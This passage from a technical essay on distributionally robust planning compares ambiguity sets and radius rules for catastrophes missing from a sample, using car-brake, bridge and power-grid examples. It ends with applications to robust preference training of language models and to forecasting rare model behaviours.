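Here $N$ is the number of observations, $k$ is the number of listed outcomes, and the last factor is the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The owner lists three outcomes: running, broken down and brake failure. So her likelihood radius is $\ln(20)/N$. The adversary can then put a probability of at most $1-e^{-r}$ on brake failure, which is exactly the 7.2% that her record of no brake failures cannot rule out.

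Total variation needs a different rule, because its φ has a kink at 1. Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, prove one for Wasserstein balls over a finite list of outcomes. The ball contains the truth with probability at least $1-\beta$ if its radius is at least

$$D\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(N+1)+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two outcomes. Setting every distance to 1 turns this into a rule for total variation. The table compares the most probability each ball allows on an outcome that never occurred, at 95% confidence.

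| Observations | Listed outcomes | Bound from the empty record | Likelihood ball | TV ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.03% | 5.2% | 68% |

The TV figures are higher partly because the TV rule holds at every sample size, whereas the chi-squared rule is an approximation that needs many observations of each outcome. But both rules give a radius that is much too large when the list of outcomes is long. The radius has to cover errors in all the probabilities at once, and the adversary can then use all of it on the catastrophe. Listing 997 more harmless states therefore raises the worst-case probability of brake failure in the owner's planner, even though she has no new information about the brakes.

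In a network of 20 power lines, any of which can fail, the list has more than a million entries. Until the planner has about 8.4 million samples, the formula's radius is above $D$ and the ball contains every distribution. Subramanyam and colleagues therefore keep only the formula's dependence on $N$. They set the radius to $\nu\sqrt{\ln(N+1)/N}$ and tune the factor $\nu$ by experiment.

For continuous outcomes described by $m$ numbers, with $m$ at least 3, the Wasserstein radius shrinks only like $N^{-1/m}$, where $N$ is the sample size. With ten numbers, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. The rule also assumes that the true distribution has a light tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become rare at an exponential rate or faster. Bounded outcomes always satisfy this assumption. If the outcomes are unbounded, a planner with no extreme events on record has little way to check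 the assumption.

*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) extends these guarantees to planning with continuous states. With a suitable radius, the worst-case cost is an upper bound on the plan's true cost with high probability. The cost estimated from the sample alone lacks this guarantee, and in one of Ramani's examples it is an upper bound at most 75% of the time, whatever the sample size. For the KL divergence, Ramani lists only an approximate version of the condition behind the guarantee.

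Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that their own formula gives plans that are too cautious, and they recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation instead. The planner tries several radii and keeps the one whose plan does best on held-back data. This is good advice for ordinary errors, but it fails for a catastrophe absent from the data, because the held-back data do not contain it either and the planner will choose a radius that does not account for it.

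No rule based on sample size can correct a faulty source of data. Ramani splits the loss from using a plan in a different environment into a statistical part, which typically vanishes as the sample grows, and a part caused by the mismatch between the two environments, which does not. The radius rules cover only the statistical part. As the number of simulator runs grows, the radius goes to zero, and so does the amount that anything the simulator leaves out can add to the worst-case expected loss.

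### Tests on networks with rare failures

Subramanyam and colleagues test their method on problems where the planner builds or schedules a network before knowing which parts will fail. In their smallest example, the planner ships goods through three middle nodes, each of which can fail. The planner buys capacity in advance and pays a penalty of 1,000 for each undelivered unit. The best plan is to build 100 units of capacity on every link.

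A planner who relies on the sample alone needs at least 1,000 observations to come within 5% of the best cost. A Wasserstein planner with a radius of 0.001 does much better with the same data. The ground metric counts the nodes that differ between two outcomes, so the failure of one node is closer to normal operation than the failure of all three.

A TV planner does no better than the non-robust one at any radius, and sometimes does worse. The TV adversary puts its probability on the worst outcome, which is the failure of all three nodes. No amount of capacity helps in that case, so the planner gains nothing by building any. Total variation reaches a catastrophe here, but one that the planner can do nothing about, and it overlooks the single failures that spare capacity would cover. (The paper also claims that φ-divergence sets in general exclude unseen outcomes. Its own TV example shows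 otherwise.)

The larger tests use three standard power-grid models, with 14, 30 and 118 connection points. Lines fail independently, and about one sample in ten contains a failure, so about 37% of ten-sample training sets contain no failure. The researchers drew 100 training sets for each sample size and tested each plan on 1,000 new samples.

| Grid | Saving over trusting the sample | Saving over planning for a fixed number of failures |
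|---|---|---|
| 14 points | about 15% | 5% |
| 30 points | about 10% | 1% |
| 118 points | about 5% | 15% |

The savings in the middle column shrank as the sample grew. On the 30-point grid, they were still as high as 10% when failures were less than half as common. Ignoring failures did little harm if they were rare and low-cost. In a separate test on a network with 20 nodes and 230 links, the saving over trusting the sample reached 7%.

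These results are good evidence that a Wasserstein set can help with failures missing from a small sample. They are weaker evidence about which set to choose, because the larger tests compare Wasserstein plans only with non-robust plans and plans for a fixed number of failures, and the small example uses total variation as its φ-divergence. The tests also suit the metric because their lines fail independently, which makes two failures much rarer than one. Subramanyam and colleagues note that in real grids one failure often triggers others. A metric that counts failed lines would then place a cascade of ten failures far from a single failure, even though one fault might cause the whole cascade.

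### A radius that follows the agent's beliefs

Ganguly and Křetínský set the radius from the agent's beliefs instead of the sample size. Their rule is

$$\varepsilon(b) = \beta\,\mathcal{H}(b), \qquad \mathcal{H}(b) = -\sum_z b(z)\ln b(z),$$

where $b(z)$ is the probability the agent gives to type $z$ of opponent. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is largest when all types are equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. In the bridge example there are two types and $\beta$ is 1. The table sets the robust values beside those of a planner with no ambiguity set.

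| Confidence that the opponent is benign | Radius | Sprint, robust | Crawl, robust | Sprint, non-robust | Crawl, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | −1,001 | −682 | −451 | 80 |
| 85% | 0.423 | −531 | −385 | −66 | 80 |
| 98.3% | 0.087 | −16 | −16 | 80 | 80 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 26 | 18 | 88 | 80 |

Both planners switch from crawling to sprinting at 98.3% confidence because the radius cancels out of the comparison. The figures come directly from the formulas, without a learning agent, so the example shows how the values respond to the agent's beliefs but not whether the rule improves decisions.

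The rule has a more serious limit for catastrophes that no listed type can cause. Suppose there is a fourth state in which the bridge collapses, worth −10,000 and at distance 1 from both the goal and the fall. Neither opponent can bring the bridge down, so the nominal model gives a collapse probability zero. A Wasserstein adversary can still reach it, and each unit of probability moved there lowers the planner's expected value by 9,000 more than moving it to the fall would. The price of the collapse is about 3,800 at 85% confidence, 504 at 99%, 9 at 99.99%, and zero at certainty, where the radius is also zero.

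The agent has learned about its opponent but not about the bridge. Suppose it starts undecided about whether the opponent is benign, and each of 20 observations is twice as likely if the opponent is benign. The agent then puts the probability that the opponent is not benign at about one in a million, and the adversary can assign a collapse a probability of at most 0.0014%. Yet 20 crossings without a collapse would rule out only collapse rates above 14%.

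Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the agent's value converges to the best achievable against the true opponent, but the proof assumes that the true type is on the list. A planner who doubts this could add a constant to the radius and shrink it only as uneventful crossings accumulate. After 1,000 such crossings, a constant of 0.003 would keep the price of a collapse at 27 or more. Identifying the opponent would then no longer be enough for the plan's value to reach the best achievable, which is reasonable if a collapse is possible.

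Entropy also doesn't measure how much the types differ. An agent that cannot tell two almost identical opponents apart gets the largest possible radius, even though confusing them hardly matters.

### Should the adversary reach unseen outcomes at all?

Love and Bayraksan advise against popping (giving probability to an unseen outcome) when the scenarios come only from observation. Yang, Shuai and Wang (2026) chose a KL set for this reason in *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring*. They study a ride-hailing platform in Chengdu that pays empty taxis to drive past 85 places and record conditions there. The cost depends on uncertain demand for rides. In simulations based on five months of trips, with 60 taxis and the usual pattern of demand, their KL method cost 4.76 yuan per taxi per hour, compared with 6.96 for a method that ignored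 uncertainty.

KL is a sensible choice for that problem because costs vary from day to day and no single bad day would ruin the platform. But Yang and colleagues are mistaken to justify it partly by saying that excluding unseen outcomes prevents "over-optimistic extrapolation". An adversary uses an unseen outcome only when it makes the worst case worse, so allowing unseen outcomes can make a plan too pessimistic but never too optimistic.

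The best argument against popping is that an absurd entry can crowd out a realistic one, because under a φ-divergence only the worst entry on the list can pop. If the car's owner adds a meteorite strike worth −10 million to her list, a TV radius of 0.10 lowers the worst-case value of driving from −4,100 to −999,100, and brake failure no longer affects that value. A Wasserstein set avoids this only if she places the meteorite strike far enough from the nominal outcomes.

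However, a sample often omits outcomes that are plainly possible. A grid with 20 lines has over a million combinations of failures, and a short record will contain almost none of them. Engineers know that every line can fail, so they have no reason to treat a missing combination as impossible. The same applies to brakes, which are known to fail in other cars. Yang and colleagues accept popping when experts or surveys identify plausible scenarios missing from the data.

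Whether to allow popping therefore depends more on how the planner drew up the list of outcomes than on the sample. If someone can explain how each unseen outcome could happen, the adversary should be able to give it positive probability. If the list includes arbitrary extremes, the planner needs to remove them before allowing popping, or use an ambiguity set that keeps their probability at zero.

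Even with popping, a planner can become less cautious as ordinary data make the worst case less severe. Love and Bayraksan give a test for when one more observation is certain to improve the worst case, assuming that the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. For a likelihood ball, improvement is certain if the adversary has cut the observed outcome's probability to less than $N/(N+1)$ of its nominal value. In the cliff example, the adversary cuts states 1, 2 and 3 to between 75% and 82% of their nominal probabilities. If the planner had 20 observations, one more in any of those states would raise the worst-case value, but the test does not guarantee an improvement after another stumble in state 4.

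A programmer can also introduce popping by accident. The exponential in the KL dual overflows when its argument exceeds about 710, so some programs cap it. Love and Bayraksan warn that such a cap can make a KL planner behave as if it could assign positive probability to outcomes that the nominal model rules out.

### Mixed sets and explicit scenarios

Divergence sets change how likely the recorded outcomes are, while Wasserstein sets change the outcomes themselves. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. It attaches a weight to every outcome and requires the weights to average 1. The adversary may then move an outcome, change its weight, or do both, and the radius limits the total change. Ordinary Wasserstein and φ-divergence sets are special cases.

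Whether a mixed set can include an unseen catastrophe depends on how the planner combines the Wasserstein and KL limits. Suppose the nominal model is certain of a safe next state. If the adversary must satisfy both limits relative to the nominal model, the KL limit rules out any change. If it may first move 1% of the probability to the catastrophe and then reweight the result within a KL radius of 0.25, it can raise that 1% to about 14%. Ganguly and Křetínský suggest a hybrid of Wasserstein and KL as future work, hoping to combine Wasserstein's ability to give probability to unseen outcomes with KL's sensitivity to bad tails.

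Sinkhorn sets, which Blanchet and colleagues also cover, are a smoothed version of Wasserstein sets. They penalise the adversary for concentrating the probability it moves on a few states. In the dual formula, a weighted average that favours bad states replaces the search for the single worst one. The weights come from a reference distribution chosen by the designer. If that distribution gives the catastrophe zero weight, the adversary cannot assign it any probability, as with the mixed set that Shen and colleagues designed for power systems. But the reference distribution need not be the sample, so the designer can spread it over every listed state.

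Often the simplest design treats the catastrophe separately. The planner uses a KL ball for ordinary errors and sets aside a fixed probability $\kappa$ for the catastrophe:

$$(1-\kappa)\times(\text{KL worst case}) + \kappa\times(\text{value of the catastrophe}).$$

For the five-state cliff with $\kappa = 0.01$, this gives 0.99 × (−3.4) − 10, or about −13.4. If the fall is worth −10,000, it gives −103.4. The KL adversary cannot scale up $\kappa$ as it can a floor in the nominal model, so the designer knows exactly how much weight the fall receives.

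The planner can also set $\kappa$ separately for each action and base it on evidence from elsewhere. With only her own forty months, the owner would have to use 7.2% for driving. If she pooled the records of similar cars and found 40,000 months without a failure, the bound would drop to 0.0075% and the expected loss to about 4 a month. Here the extra records help far more than a change of ambiguity set could.

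### What the planner still has to supply

No ambiguity set can assign probability to an outcome that is missing from the state space. The owner could add a catch-all state for anything she has not thought of, but she would have to guess its value and its distance from the other states.

The ambiguity set also doesn't determine the value assigned to a listed catastrophe. In the cliff example, overstating the harm of the fall by 1,000 lowers the worst-case value by 250 under total variation and 400 under Wasserstein. The KL worst case doesn't change, but only because it leaves out the fall.

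A Wasserstein set also needs a metric. Subramanyam and colleagues ask that outcomes close together have similar probabilities and that rarer outcomes lie further from normal operation. The planner must therefore judge how rare events that have never happened are before choosing the distances. As a result, the metric already contains a rough estimate of the catastrophe's probability, even though the planner doesn't have to state one.

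### Preference training and rare model behaviour

Researchers have begun to use the same sets to train language models. In Zhu and colleagues' analogy, the nominal model is a collection of human preferences, and the adversary shifts those preferences instead of the next state. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to a prompt, one of which people preferred. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the average training loss with the worst average loss over distributions in a ball around the data, using a KL ball in one version and a Wasserstein ball in another.

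As in planning, the KL set only reweights the recorded examples, while the Wasserstein set can also move them (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A KL adversary can therefore give more weight to a rare subject such as drug doses only if some of the recorded pairs concern it. A Wasserstein adversary could move other examples towards that subject, but how easily depends on a distance between texts, which may not match what people consider similar. The same survey lists other limits, including systematically wrong preference labels and lower average quality from too much caution.

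The adversary in this kind of training also targets examples with a high training loss, which are not necessarily the most harmful ones. A response that would cause a disaster adds little to the loss if the model already ranks it below the preferred answer. These methods are therefore better suited to changes in whose preferences the data represent than to unseen catastrophes.

Ganguly and Křetínský propose their belief-based radius for language-model agents that use tools while uncertain about their surroundings. They say the main remaining goal is to test it on real agents. Such an agent could become certain about its user while having no information about a faulty tool, and the radius would then shrink to zero, as it did at the bridge.

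Other work tries to estimate the missing probability directly. A developer who sees no failure in a million test queries can rule out only rates above about 3 in a million, so a billion queries could still produce up to about 3,000 failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test query, rather than only counting failures. It then fits a curve to the highest of these probabilities and extends it to the number of queries expected in use.

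This forecast can give a behaviour a positive nominal probability before anyone has seen it in normal use, and even a KL planner could then account for it. The forecast depends on the test queries representing later ones and on the highest probabilities following the fitted curve. The paper suggests checking the fit as new evidence arrives, and notes that developers can also search for inputs that trigger the behaviour. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but it does not show how often ordinary users would cause it.
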